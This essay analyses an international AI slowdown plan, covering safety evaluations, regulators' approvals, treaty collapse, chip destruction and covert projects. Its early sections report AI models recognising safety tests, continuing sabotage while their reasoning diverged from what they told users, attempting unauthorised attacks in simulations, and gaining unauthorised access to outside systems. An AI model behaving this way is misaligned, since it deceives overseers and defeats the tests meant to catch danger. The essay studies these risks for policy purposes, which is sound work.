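If most of the dangerous systems recognise the tests, so that only 20% of them fail, the share rises to about 26%. Regulators would then learn almost nothing from a pass. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because a system that recognised one would probably recognise the others.

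Disguising a test is hard. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to conceal where it was, but the agent still worked out the institute's name. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. This sensible rule would stop developers from explaining away bad results, but it would not make good results more trustworthy.

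Tests can still reveal a lot. In September 2026 AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Evaluators can also compare a model's private reasoning with what it tells users. AISI did this in tests where a model's earlier work already included reasoning about sabotage. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match what it told users in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two earlier models. AISI doesn't know why the rate was so much higher. It could detect the mismatch only because these models reason in text that people can read, which is a good reason to use the slowdown to keep models' reasoning readable.

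Extra years make regulators less likely to approve a dangerous system if researchers use the time to find better ways of detecting hidden aims. Experience with the existing tests won't be enough, and the systems may get better at recognising those tests in the meantime.

### Accepting a weak safety case

Regulators can also approve a system with visible faults or obvious gaps in its safety case because refusing would be expensive. In the 2031 example, a ban means giving up a very profitable technology. Officials might also fear that a covert project will use it anyway.

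Tests can miss a dangerous fault because they include too few runs. A fault that appears in 9 of 43 runs is easy to notice, but if all 43 had gone well, the true rate could still have been 7%, since a fault that common would be absent from about 4% of 43-run tests. A clean result would be poor evidence that a system is safe when people intend to run a billion copies of it. A regulator under pressure might still accept it because the developer had done the tests and found nothing.

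Outside reviewers can make it harder for regulators to approve a dangerous system unnoticed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR published its original review, a second version that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and a list of the differences. Readers could therefore see how the reviewers' opinion had changed, which would be valuable in a dispute over a safety case.

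Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also let METR, an outside evaluator, examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reports that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. These four companies agreed to this while racing each other, so regulators should be able to obtain at least as much access under a treaty.

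But METR couldn't stop any of these companies from releasing a model. A reviewer whose verdict could cost a company billions would face much more pressure, and the company would have a strong reason to look for a friendlier reviewer. METR's work shows that deep access is practical, but it is weaker evidence of whether reviewers would stay independent when the risk was high and they could refuse approval.

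Plan A should weaken some of the commercial pressure. A company that has to publish a new method can't keep the advantage for long, so it has less reason to persuade a regulator that a dangerous method is safe. But it could still profit from being first, and the whole industry would benefit from looser rules.

A longer slowdown could make regulators either more or less likely to approve a dangerous system. They could set precedents and insist on the same standard for everyone, and without a race, a refusal would mean a delay rather than the loss of the lead. But a slowdown from 2029 to 2040 would also include three US presidential elections, and each year without a disaster would make the restrictions look less necessary. With experience, officials seem likely to get better at finding flaws in a safety case faster than they become willing to reject one.

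### Handing over authority too soon

A handoff requires an AI with good judgement as well as a safe one. An honest AI could still be bad at deciding which research to trust or when to take a risk. If people gave it authority that they couldn't easily take back, its bad judgement could cause a disaster even if it never deceived anyone.

Greenblatt and a co-author doubt that a company in a race would choose a clear moment to hand authority to AIs. They expect companies to say that people are still in charge while the AIs become too fast for anyone to follow. They think this is more dangerous than deliberately handing authority to a system that people have prepared for the job. So authority can pass to AIs too soon even if managers refuse to hand it over because they think refusing is cautious.

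People already need AI to check AI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of unauthorised access to outside systems. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million records, and Claude reviewed those. One person spending a minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. Regulators under Plan A would have far more to read, and they would probably ask AIs to summarise the published research. They could then be relying on AIs with the same fault they were looking for, well before any official handoff.

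A slowdown gives people time to practise with small, reversible handoffs to AIs, but they could also become more dependent on AIs during that time. In AI 2040's story, few Americans still have jobs by the late 2030s, so regulators probably no longer do most of their own analysis. More years make a premature handoff less likely only if governments pay enough people to keep checking the work after AIs can do it faster and more cheaply.

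### Would openness and practice improve judgement?

Kokotajlo expects regulators to improve as the deal goes on, especially because they and everyone else could study the published research. Anthropic's search gives some support for this, because preparing for outside scrutiny exposed a mistake before the outsiders had looked at anything. The first scan covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents, but it missed some records it should have included. Staff discovered the gap while gathering material to share with METR, and the missed records revealed a fourth incident from seven months earlier.

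AISI also learned from its accident. It no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, and it has improved its monitoring. But a model's hidden aim would not be visible in the way this failure was.

Openness doesn't guarantee agreement either. AISI and Anthropic studied the same incident and still disagreed about why newer models did better. In the 2031 example, Chinese and American regulators see the same research and reach opposite conclusions. The plan also acknowledges that if companies had to publish every result, they might avoid safety research that could embarrass them. Later systems may also be trained on published tests, which could make those tests easier for them to recognise, so regulators would need to keep some tests secret.

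Kokotajlo expects a mistake to come early, which is reasonable if approvals stay about equally hard. Suppose the first of ten approvals has a 5% chance of being a dangerous mistake, and experience reduces that chance by 30% with each later approval. The chance of at least one mistake is then about 15%, and most of it comes from the first three decisions. An early mistake would also involve a weaker system, so people would have a better chance of recovering, unless they had already used the system's faulty research to build its successors.

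The last approval is different because it allows development towards superintelligence. Regulators would have spent years judging systems no more capable than human experts and would have no experience with systems far more capable than that. If the chance of a mistake went back up to 5% for that decision, the total would rise to about 19%. A mistake in that decision would also be the hardest to undo. Regulators who doubted the safety case could keep the pause in place, but only for as long as the agreement lasted.

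## What happens to the risk if the agreement collapses?

Lifland estimates a 35–40% chance that the deal will dissolve or lose much of its force within five years. The danger would then depend mainly on how fast the renewed race went and on whether governments destroyed the chips that would speed it up.

### How a deal could end

A new government could decide that the restrictions have done their job. In one scenario Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours, the deal has gone reasonably well for several years, researchers have made real progress on alignment, and the United States elects a president who is keen on AI. Some American companies say they can now see a safe path to superintelligence, and they set their AIs to improving themselves. China, Russia and the Europeans are less convinced, but they think things will probably be fine and don't want to wreck their own economies over a danger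 that may not be real. The United States calls their bluff and goes ahead. In this scenario, progress on alignment leads to the collapse by making the remaining caution look increasingly excessive.

A new administration also ended the restrictions in about two of the project's roughly ten Plan A games. Ten games are too few to estimate how often a real deal would end this way.

A war over Taiwan could end the deal for reasons unrelated to AI. It would also make it harder for the two governments to control the supply of chips together, as the deal requires, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes many of them.

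Disputes over what is safe could weaken the deal more gradually, because Plan A leaves the parties to settle them by bargaining. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan points out that the World Trade Organization, by contrast, gives its members a procedure for settling trade disputes. In the scenario, the 2031 dispute over AI that learns on the job ends well, but the two presidents would have to get through many such disputes in a decade.

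Finally, the two sides could stop letting each other monitor their data centres. This happened with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Even so, both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads. They could be patient because neither could build a decisive number of new warheads quickly. Patience would be much harder if each government feared the other might be weeks from superintelligence.

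### Why the second race would be faster

Plan A holds back AI software while the world keeps building chips. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research nonprofit Forethought, compares this to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with kindling. The AI 2040 team estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The table applies that estimate to the team's projected growth in compute, for an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

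| Deal collapses at the start of | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1× | 1× | 1 year |
| 2033 | about 100× | about 25× | about 2 weeks |
| 2034 | about 600× | about 90× | about 4 days |
| 2040 | about 10,000× | about 600× | about 14 hours |

Most of the speed-up comes early, because compute grows about fivefold a year until the end of 2033 and much more slowly after that. A deal that collapsed after four years would therefore create much of the danger of one that collapsed after ten, but allow less than half the time for research.

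Kokotajlo suggests a milder example, in which a race that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033. That fits an increase in compute of between ten and a hundred times. The longest extrapolations in the table are the least reliable. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and some experiments may take days to run however many chips are available. The chips would also be spread among many companies, most of which would still have customers to serve. But even if the 2040 figure were wrong by a factor of 30, the explosion would take less than three weeks, which is very little time to notice and correct a fault in an AI.

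The overhang includes training methods as well as chips. If the deal failed, a company could immediately adopt every published method that regulators had banned. Many more companies and countries would also be able to start an intelligence explosion, because the plan deliberately helps them catch up.

These changes make the deal less stable and its collapse more dangerous. A government that suspects its rival of starting an explosion has months to find out if the explosion takes a year. If it takes only a few days, waiting for proof could mean losing, so the government has a reason to move first even if it only fears a breach.

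### Destroying what the deal built

AI 2040 proposes that, if the deal fails, each power destroy the data centres its rival has built since the signing. Larsen and his co-authors call this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Each power keeps a stock of chips in storage about as large as the one it had before the deal, and these chips are exempt from destruction.

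Kokotajlo explains two ways to let each country put the other's data centres out of use if the deal fails, and recommends using both. In the first, American chips work only as long as they keep receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips need one from the United States. Either side can shut down the other's data centres by withholding the code, without hurting anyone. The second method is much cruder, and is a backup in case someone finds a way around the code. The United States builds its new data centres in a country like Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its own in a country like Canada. If the deal failed, each side could send troops to seize the other's buildings, and the staff would presumably wreck the chips before letting an enemy have them. This would be far less likely to start a world war than an attack on data centres in Northern Virginia.

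The host countries would want something in return, such as a share of the data centres or a say in how AI develops. They would also be able to destroy the chips, so negotiators would have to agree on exactly who could do that and when. Kokotajlo thinks it very plausible that the talks would fail over this.

Destroying a country's data centres helps only if it happens quickly. Suppose inspectors and officials need three days to detect a breach, confirm it and act. At the growth rates in the table, the explosion would by then be a fifth complete for a breach in early 2033, three quarters complete for one in early 2034, and long finished for one in 2040. A country planning a breach could also copy its AI's trained weights and best methods out of the data centres beforehand, then rebuild with a head start. Forethought therefore argues that the other side would also have to destroy the chip factories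 and the robots that could quickly build new ones. By the late 2030s, that would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

Stopping an intelligence explosion is harder still when more countries are involved. If Europe caught up with the leaders, it might put some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could then no longer stop a European project without Chinese help, and China and Europe together could start an explosion that the United States couldn't stop.

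### Whether a government would go through with it

The comparison with nuclear weapons is less reassuring than it sounds. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but under Plan A it protects a country that breaches the agreement, because a rival that responds by destroying that country's chips can expect to lose its own.

China would have particular reason not to set off the mutual destruction of chips. Forethought puts the planned shares of the world's compute in 2040 at 35% for the United States and 20% for China, while the chips in storage are split 80% to 8%. Mutual destruction would therefore reduce China's compute from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. If an American company broke the deal, China could either race from a fairly strong position or destroy both countries' chips and race from a weak one. Its leaders would choose destruction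 only if they were convinced that the race itself was likely to kill them.

Kokotajlo accepts that the losses would be huge, and he wants them to be. If governments had little to lose from the destruction, one might threaten it over a tariff. Because they would lose so much, he expects them to use it only against something they fear even more, and to handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. He infers that if the other powers let an American project go ahead, they must have judged it fairly safe, and that the world would still be in a better position than it is today.

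That inference is weaker the more a government would lose by acting. Suppose a government considers the loss of its chips, factories and robots a twentieth as bad as an AI catastrophe. It should destroy them only if doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than five percentage points. If it thinks a rival's project has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that destroying the chips would reduce this to 6%, the four-point reduction is too small and it will do nothing. Everyone will then face a 10% risk, even though nobody considered that low. The actual risk could also be much higher than the government's estimate.

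Domestic politics would add to the hesitation. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against limits on its chip exports, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater. It suggests handing the decision to reliable AI systems as the overhang grows. These systems would bomb the data centres of any country that broke the treaty.

A system that destroys chips when someone breaks the treaty would need an unmistakable sign of a violation, and there may not be one. The critic of the AI Futures Project's plan notes that radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, whereas evidence of a dangerous AI project would have to come from experts who often disagree. An automatic system could destroy much of the world's economy over a false alarm. The critic also worries that governments would use the system for other purposes. A country that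 depended less on chips than its rival might trigger it to gain an advantage, or an erratic president might do so on a whim. The plan therefore needs governments to be willing to destroy the chips in an emergency and to be trusted not to do it otherwise, but measures that help with one tend to make the other harder.

### Would the world be worse off than without a deal?

Kokotajlo wants things to "kind of return to the pre-deal status quo" after a breakdown. If that worked, a failed deal would leave the world no worse off than if nobody had tried. The world might be better off, because researchers would have had extra years to study alignment and officials would have practised judging safety cases.

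But even if the chips were destroyed, companies would still know all the published methods, including the banned ones, and China would have caught up in algorithms and probably in chip design. Forethought considers a Chinese victory in the renewed race very plausible and fears it would lead to a global dictatorship, though it thinks Plan A lowers the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship. If governments didn't go through with destroying the chips, the race would resume with the whole overhang in place.

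The overhang matters more if a race without a deal would have been less dangerous. If an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99% likely to end in extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. But suppose that a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and that the risk without a deal was only 10%. A failed deal could then cause an explosion that wouldn't otherwise have happened. People who think AI takeover is unlikely therefore have more reason than others to fear a deal that collapses.

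The proposed "Plan A*", which limits chips instead of software, would leave much less of an overhang. Forethought leans towards starting with this plan because governments could change course later. It is easy to allow more chips, but few governments would agree to destroy valuable ones.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with such a plan but prefers his own, partly because algorithms, unlike chips, can't be destroyed once they exist. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to be misaligned than larger numbers of a familiar kind. Plentiful chips would also make safer designs easier to use. If the safest design needed ten times as much compute as its rivals, a world still building data centres could supply that within a year or two, while a world that had stopped would have to accept much slower AI.

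Both arguments are sound. More chips probably lower the risk if the agreement holds, and fewer chips lower it if the agreement breaks down, so the choice should depend on how likely the agreement is to last.

### What durability is worth

The formula given earlier, $R = h\,r_h + (1-h)\,r_b$, can show how much this matters. Suppose that the agreement needs to last ten years and that its chance of breaking down is the same each year, $b$. Then the probability that it holds is

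$$h = (1-b)^{10}.$$

The risk levels in this example are illustrative. Suppose the risk of takeover is 10% if the agreement holds ($r_h$) and 50% in a race without any deal. If governments destroy the new chips after a breakdown and the world returns to its earlier state, the risk after a breakdown ($r_b$) is also 50%. If they leave the chips alone, suppose the faster race raises $r_b$ to 75%.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Chance of lasting ten years | Remaining risk if the chips are destroyed | Remaining risk if they are not |
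|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 90% | 14% | 16% |
| 2% | 82% | 17% | 22% |
| 4% | 66% | 23% | 32% |
| 9% | 39% | 34% | 50% |
| 15% | 20% | 42% | 62% |

The agreement's durability can move the remaining risk from 10% to more than 40%, with no change in alignment or regulation. This range is wider than the range of published estimates for a slowdown. Two people who agree completely about the technical problem could therefore give very different estimates because one trusts treaties more.

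If the yearly chance of breakdown is 4% and destruction is reliable, halving that chance lowers the remaining risk by about six percentage points, while halving $r_h$ through better research and regulation lowers it by only about three. If the yearly chance is 1%, halving it lowers the risk by about two points, and halving $r_h$ lowers it by between four and five. The two reductions are roughly equal when the yearly chance is a little over 2%, so diplomacy should come before safety research only for someone who thinks the chance is higher than that.

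In the last column, attempting a deal does more harm than good once the yearly chance of breakdown passes about 9%, because the remaining risk then exceeds the 50% risk of a race without a deal. Lifland's estimate of 35–40% over five years also works out at about 9% a year, but it includes cases in which the deal only loses much of its force. A weakened deal could still do some good, so his estimate doesn't imply that trying would be a mistake. It does mean the plan's value could depend heavily on whether governments would really destroy the chips.

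Someone who is less worried about the risk without a deal needs a treaty that is less likely to collapse. For example, if the risk is 10% without a deal, 2% with a deal that holds, and 40% with a deal that collapses and leaves the overhang behind, then attempting a deal increases the overall risk when the yearly chance of collapse is above about 2.3%.

Assuming a constant yearly chance of collapse is a simplification. Breakdowns would probably cluster around elections and crises, and the risk after a breakdown would change over time. A deal that failed in its ninth year would leave much more alignment research than one that failed in its second, but also a much larger overhang. A late collapse would be safer than an early one only if alignment research improves faster than the race speeds up.

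### What past treaties suggest

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that an AI deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two because it probably won't last much longer. He cites the START treaties and the nuclear deal with Iran. The first START treaty expired in December 2009, and New START took effect more than a year later. The arrangement survived that gap because both governments wanted another treaty. The table lists other well-known agreements.

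| Agreement | Took effect | What happened | Years in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923 | Japan gave notice, and the treaty ended in 1936 | 13 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 1961 | Still in force | 65 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | Still in force, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | 56 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | The United States withdrew in 2002 | 30 |
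| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988 | The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating | 31 |
| START I | 1994 | Expired on schedule in 2009 | 15 |
| New START | 2011 | Russia suspended it in 2023 | 12 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016 | The United States withdrew in 2018 | 2 |

Leaving out the two treaties still in force, these agreements lasted a combined 103 years and broke down five times, or about once every 20 years. That is a yearly chance of about 5%, close to the roughly 4% that Lifland's estimate implies for outright dissolution. Including those two treaties lowers the chance to about 2%. In the example above, with the chips destroyed, yearly rates of 5% and 2% would put the remaining risk at about 26% and 18%, respectively.

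However, seven of the eight agreements lasted at least ten years. This record is encouraging for a plan that needs about a decade, but much less so for one that needs several decades. It supports Alexander's conclusion about the length of the deal and suggests that the Iran agreement, his most alarming example, was unusually short-lived.

The sample of eight famous treaties is small and makes treaties look more reliable than they are. It omits SALT II, which the United States never ratified, and START II, which never took effect. An estimate of remaining risk that starts when governments *sign* a deal should include such failures too.

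An AI agreement would also be harder to keep than most of these agreements. The Antarctic Treaty has lasted, but no country had much to gain from fighting there. The nuclear treaties let each superpower keep enough weapons to destroy the other, so a little cheating couldn't decide a war. The winner of a renewed AI race might gain a decisive advantage, and the members of an AI agreement would have to keep renegotiating what AI may do as the technology changed.

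The Washington Naval Treaty may be the closest comparison, because it limited one of the main sources of military power among countries that were still competing. It allowed Japan three tons of large warships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Many Japanese officers resented that ratio, and Japan eventually left the treaty. Chinese officials could similarly resent an AI agreement that locked in a large American lead.

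### Prospects between Washington and Beijing in 2026

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown. Experts at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, assessed them in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). By then, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The think tank's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advised readers not to count the two leaders out. That cautious verdict concerns whether they would act at all. A decade of inspections and data centres that could be destroyed would require far more of them than a first agreement.

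Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that fear of a common danger may not be enough to produce a stable agreement. The American and Chinese governments could both dread uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees the best research, and who inspects sites linked to the military. Plan A appeals to China by letting it catch up, which is what Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that kept America well ahead would look to Beijing like containment. If the two sides signed anyway, they would probably keep arguing about relative power, and each new government could reopen the question.

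Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal. Americans may take loss of control more seriously, but being ahead makes it easier to believe that everything is fine. He expects China to want a deal once it realises that it can't catch up. The critic of the AI Futures Project's plan is less sure that China will ever believe it can't catch up. China trails by perhaps eight months in AI models but leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. As a confident rising power, it may see no need for such an intrusive treaty.

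Smuggling could spoil a deal that both governments wanted. American export controls have pushed some of China's chip purchases onto the black market, and Kokotajlo worries that even the Chinese government may not know where all the chips are. The government could then honestly declare every chip it knew about and still look as if it were hiding a secret project. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

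If China signs because it is losing the race, that reason will weaken as Plan A works, since the plan lets Chinese companies catch up within a few years. By the mid-2030s, China would need a different reason to stay. That reason could be fear of losing control of AI, but only if Chinese leaders had come to share it.

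## Could secret projects or cheaper training defeat the agreement?

An agreement can stay in force and still fail if someone builds superintelligence outside it. A government might do so secretly with hidden chips, or training might become so cheap that it no longer requires a large data centre. Both dangers grow with time, which limits how long a slowdown can safely last.

### How much compute could stay hidden

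Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress would be in large data centres owned by big companies, leaving roughly 1% elsewhere. Scott Alexander gives a slightly higher figure in Astral Codex Ten, 1.5% of existing chips. Both figures are closer to an upper limit on a covert project's size than to an estimate of it, because a government would have to secretly collect nearly all of those chips to reach them. In AI 2040's branch about a Chinese covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The team imagined the site underneath a hydroelectric power station and worked out how much power it would need and how smugglers would supply the chips.

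A covert project would struggle to make its own AI hardware. A commenter on AI Futures Project's launch post notes that China has been trying since about 2019 to build the machines that print the most advanced chips. Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen finished a prototype in 2025 and that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028. If a well-funded national programme needs about nine years, a project hiding from inspectors would probably need longer. But China may have such machines by the 2030s, and inspectors would then have more factories to watch.

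Cheating inside declared data centres could matter more than hidden chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work so that auditors can check how much goes into making AI more capable. They consider basic logging too easy to cheat, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to deceive. If all of that 6% went into forbidden research, it would be several times the compute that Kokotajlo expects outside large data centres. Plan A adds public research logs and inspectors from rival countries, which should shrink the error. Cheating companies would also have to pool their compute to use it as one project.

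### How 1% of the chips becomes more than a decade of work

Another commenter on the launch post didn't understand why, in the covert branch, one year of work would take more than ten, especially when the research is public. The lawful companies agree to slow down when they are about a year from superintelligence, but the covert project doesn't match the best human experts until about 2043 or reach superintelligence until about 2044.

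One of the plan's authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress. The "one year" means a year of racing with about 100 million H100-equivalents, the half of the world's 200 million that would have gone into AI research. The covert project has only a 200th as many.

Larsen gives the team's estimate that ten times less compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. The table applies this estimate to an explosion that would otherwise take a year, assuming that the covert project uses all its chips for research and that the same rule holds for cuts of more than tenfold.

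| Hidden share of the world's compute | Cut in research compute | If ten times less is 3.5 times slower | If 6 times slower | If 8 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 200-fold | 18 years | 62 years | 120 years |
| 1% | 50-fold | 8 years | 21 years | 34 years |
| 1.5% | 33-fold | 7 years | 15 years | 24 years |
| 5% | 10-fold | 3.5 years | 6 years | 8 years |

The central figure for 1.5% fits Alexander's statement that a covert project would need more than a decade. But the covert branch uses 0.25% and takes only about 14 years, much less than the 62 years in the table. The team's full model is more detailed than this rule, and part of the difference is presumably because the covert project can use the world's published methods. So the author explained why a shortage of chips would slow the project, but the commenter was right that public research would speed it up.

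If inspectors miss 5% of the world's compute instead of 1%, the central estimate falls from 21 years to six, which is too short for a ten-year slowdown. Every figure in the table also halves if the companies are six months from superintelligence when the deal begins. Larsen writes that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain about them.

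A covert project could also skip much of the work by stealing a lawful system's trained weights, or by distillation, which is training its own model on a stronger model's answers. In the scenario, the governments quickly become confident that they can prevent theft, and Larsen says they could stay paused until they had that confidence. But if thieves took an expert-level system in 2035, they would have what the covert project doesn't build until 2043, and they might reach superintelligence while everyone else was still pausing.

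### Would anyone notice in time?

Kokotajlo argues more generally against worrying too much about small secret projects. If such a project could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny share of the world's compute, the large companies could probably do it in a few months, so anyone who fears a secret project should fear the present race even more.

This is a good reason to prefer the agreement to a race, but it doesn't make the agreement safe, because companies that comply don't use their advantage. In the scenario, they hold their AI at expert level from 2035 to 2040 while the covert project catches up, and they finish about four years ahead of it. If alignment took until 2045, an undiscovered covert project would finish first.

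The authors expect to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, thanks to better verification and AI-designed lie detectors. One of them puts the chance of such lie detectors at only about two thirds if AI pauses at the level of top human experts. Ordinary spying may also work. One commenter, who would rather dismantle the chip industry, thinks spies would be more than 70% likely to uncover a covert project if that happened. The same commenter believes that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use. If so, a 14-year project would have to replace all its chips at least twice. That would be very hard if the chip factories had closed, but easier under Plan A, where factories would be producing enormous numbers of chips.

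Suppose there is a 40% chance that some government starts a covert project, a 30% chance that the project escapes discovery, and a 20% chance that it then finishes before the lawful projects do. If a hurried project that finished first always led to takeover, covert projects would add 2.4 percentage points to the risk, about a third of Greenblatt's 7%. If the pause were long enough for every undiscovered project to finish, covert projects would add 12 points. The real increase might be smaller, since a longer pause also gives spies more time to discover them.

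The 40% is hard to estimate. Some commenters think that governments frightened enough to sign would be too frightened to cheat. Another replies that each government could still gain power by slightly exceeding any agreed limit, so fear would lead them to set a lower limit and then break it.

One of the authors imagines a complete halt in which negotiations are still going on in 2040, while a covert project with 100,000 chips has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times better and is a few years from automating AI research. Lawful systems would be far ahead of that project under Plan A, but not under a halt. The commenter who wants to dismantle the chip industry answers that, in a world without large data centres or robots, a secret AI would have to build them, and other countries would probably notice. Under Plan A, the commenter argues, it could try to seize a few percent of the huge data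 centres and robot workforce that already existed.

### When training gets cheaper

Even perfect control of today's large data centres wouldn't be enough forever. Alexander points out that academic hardware may one day train AIs that now need a data centre the size of a city. Once dangerous AIs can be trained on such hardware, governments that distrust each other can't make a reliable deal, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks that some cheap measures could delay this, but that stopping it entirely might take authoritarian-seeming controls or a general economic slowdown.

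Training gets cheaper as chips cost less for the same amount of computing and better algorithms need less of it. In July 2026, a commenter on the launch post guessed that hardware and software each improve between 100-fold and 1,000-fold per decade, or from about 58% a year to a doubling every year. At those rates, a system that cost $1 billion to train would cost between $1 million and $10 million five years later.

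Better software alone could undo the limits on chips. The table assumes that reaching superintelligence within a year would take 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and it shows how long it would be until better algorithms let a smaller group do the same. The last two columns also assume that regulation halves the pace of algorithmic improvement.

| Chips available | 100-fold per decade | 1,000-fold per decade | 100-fold, at half pace | 1,000-fold, at half pace |
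|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (AI 2040's covert project) | 12 years | 8 years | 23 years | 15 years |
| 1,000 (a university cluster) | 25 years | 17 years | 50 years | 33 years |
| 16 (the limit for unmonitored owners in MIRI's draft treaty) | 34 years | 23 years | 68 years | 45 years |

On these numbers, universities pose little threat to a ten-year slowdown but could defeat one lasting several decades. Cheaper chips would shorten the times in the second and third rows for anyone with a fixed budget. If hardware improved as fast as software at full pace, the university's time would fall to about 8 to 13 years.

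The commenter who wants to dismantle the chip industry doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. In the commenter's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its AI smoother to use, and academics suspect that the data also makes it smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and is busy with complaints about bias and about a data centre harming fish. By the time it holds its first talks with India, European and American companies have probably copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over a system that seems only slightly better.

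Algorithmic progress can also come in sudden jumps, which steady yearly rates don't show. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures algorithmic advances by their "compute-equivalent gain", where a gain of 2 means that developers can get the same result with half the compute. It quotes Dario Amodei as saying that leading companies often find gains of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally about 10. At the slower rate in the table, one tenfold gain equals five years of progress, so governments could lose that much of their margin in a month.

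### Could someone find a better method on a small machine?

All these estimates assume that algorithms improve gradually and that superintelligence needs a great deal of compute for years. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher quoted by a commenter in the discussion of AI Futures Project's launch post, instead thinks the main obstacle to human-level AI is finding a new kind of algorithm, and that researchers could find it by experimenting with very small models and publishing their results. Once they did, he would expect tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train superintelligence from scratch.

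If Byrnes is right, limits on large data centres do little to delay the discovery, and how long a slowdown stays safe depends mostly on luck. A 3% chance of discovery each year, for example, would compound to 26% over ten years and 53% over 25. Anyone applying Carlsmith's test for waiting would then have to count the chance of discovery as a downside of each extra year.

Another commenter largely rejects this view, estimating that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. A method's advantage may appear only in a large model, or researchers may need thousands of expensive experiments to find the method. If so, small groups would make few discoveries, and "Plan A*", which restricts chips, would also slow algorithmic progress. The original Plan A would slow it less, because data centre construction would continue and companies could use those data centres to make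 the discoveries.

A government can't rule out Byrnes's view just because recent progress has used a lot of compute. Companies with enormous data centres naturally found improvements that suited that hardware, and nobody knows what they would have found without it.

### Would publishing the research help those outside?

A critic commenting on the launch post opposes Plan A's openness. He would let only researchers with security clearances see advanced work and would make passing it on a serious crime. He argues that most AI progress so far has come from open publication, such as the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

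The critic would have Chinese and American officials sit in each other's laboratories. Another commenter notes a weakness in this proposal, because both governments would learn of any extremely efficient method, and they are the two most able to run a large covert project. Keeping the method secret would help keep it from smaller groups, but it wouldn't stop Washington or Beijing from using it covertly.

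Openness would also make cheating in declared data centres easier to catch. Kokotajlo contrasts live public logs with monthly audits, which leave a company free to do what it likes between visits. The plan's authors also expect companies to spend less on new algorithms if competitors can copy them at once. But the freedom to publish attracts good researchers, and according to a comment on the launch post, Dean conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation.

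Some improvements are also easier to copy than others. Anyone can reuse a new network design after reading a paper, but a huge library of training exercises, or software built around one company's chips, is much harder to reproduce. Regulators could steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, provided they could tell in advance which those were.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by someone who works at METR, expects the world to settle for less than full publication, because publishing everything would wipe out companies' valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead. The likely substitute is auditing by outside organisations. Audits would leak fewer methods to covert projects, which should let the slowdown safely last longer, but fewer people would be looking for mistakes. Governments could begin with audits and require publication later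 if audits proved too weak. Starting with publication would be irreversible, because published algorithms can't be made secret again.

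## How much of the remaining risk comes from people rather than AI?

Lifland gives AI 2040's Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover but only a 42% chance of a great future. The 30-point difference represents futures in which AI systems never seize power but the outcome is still bad, or at least much worse than it could have been.

### What could fill the 30 points

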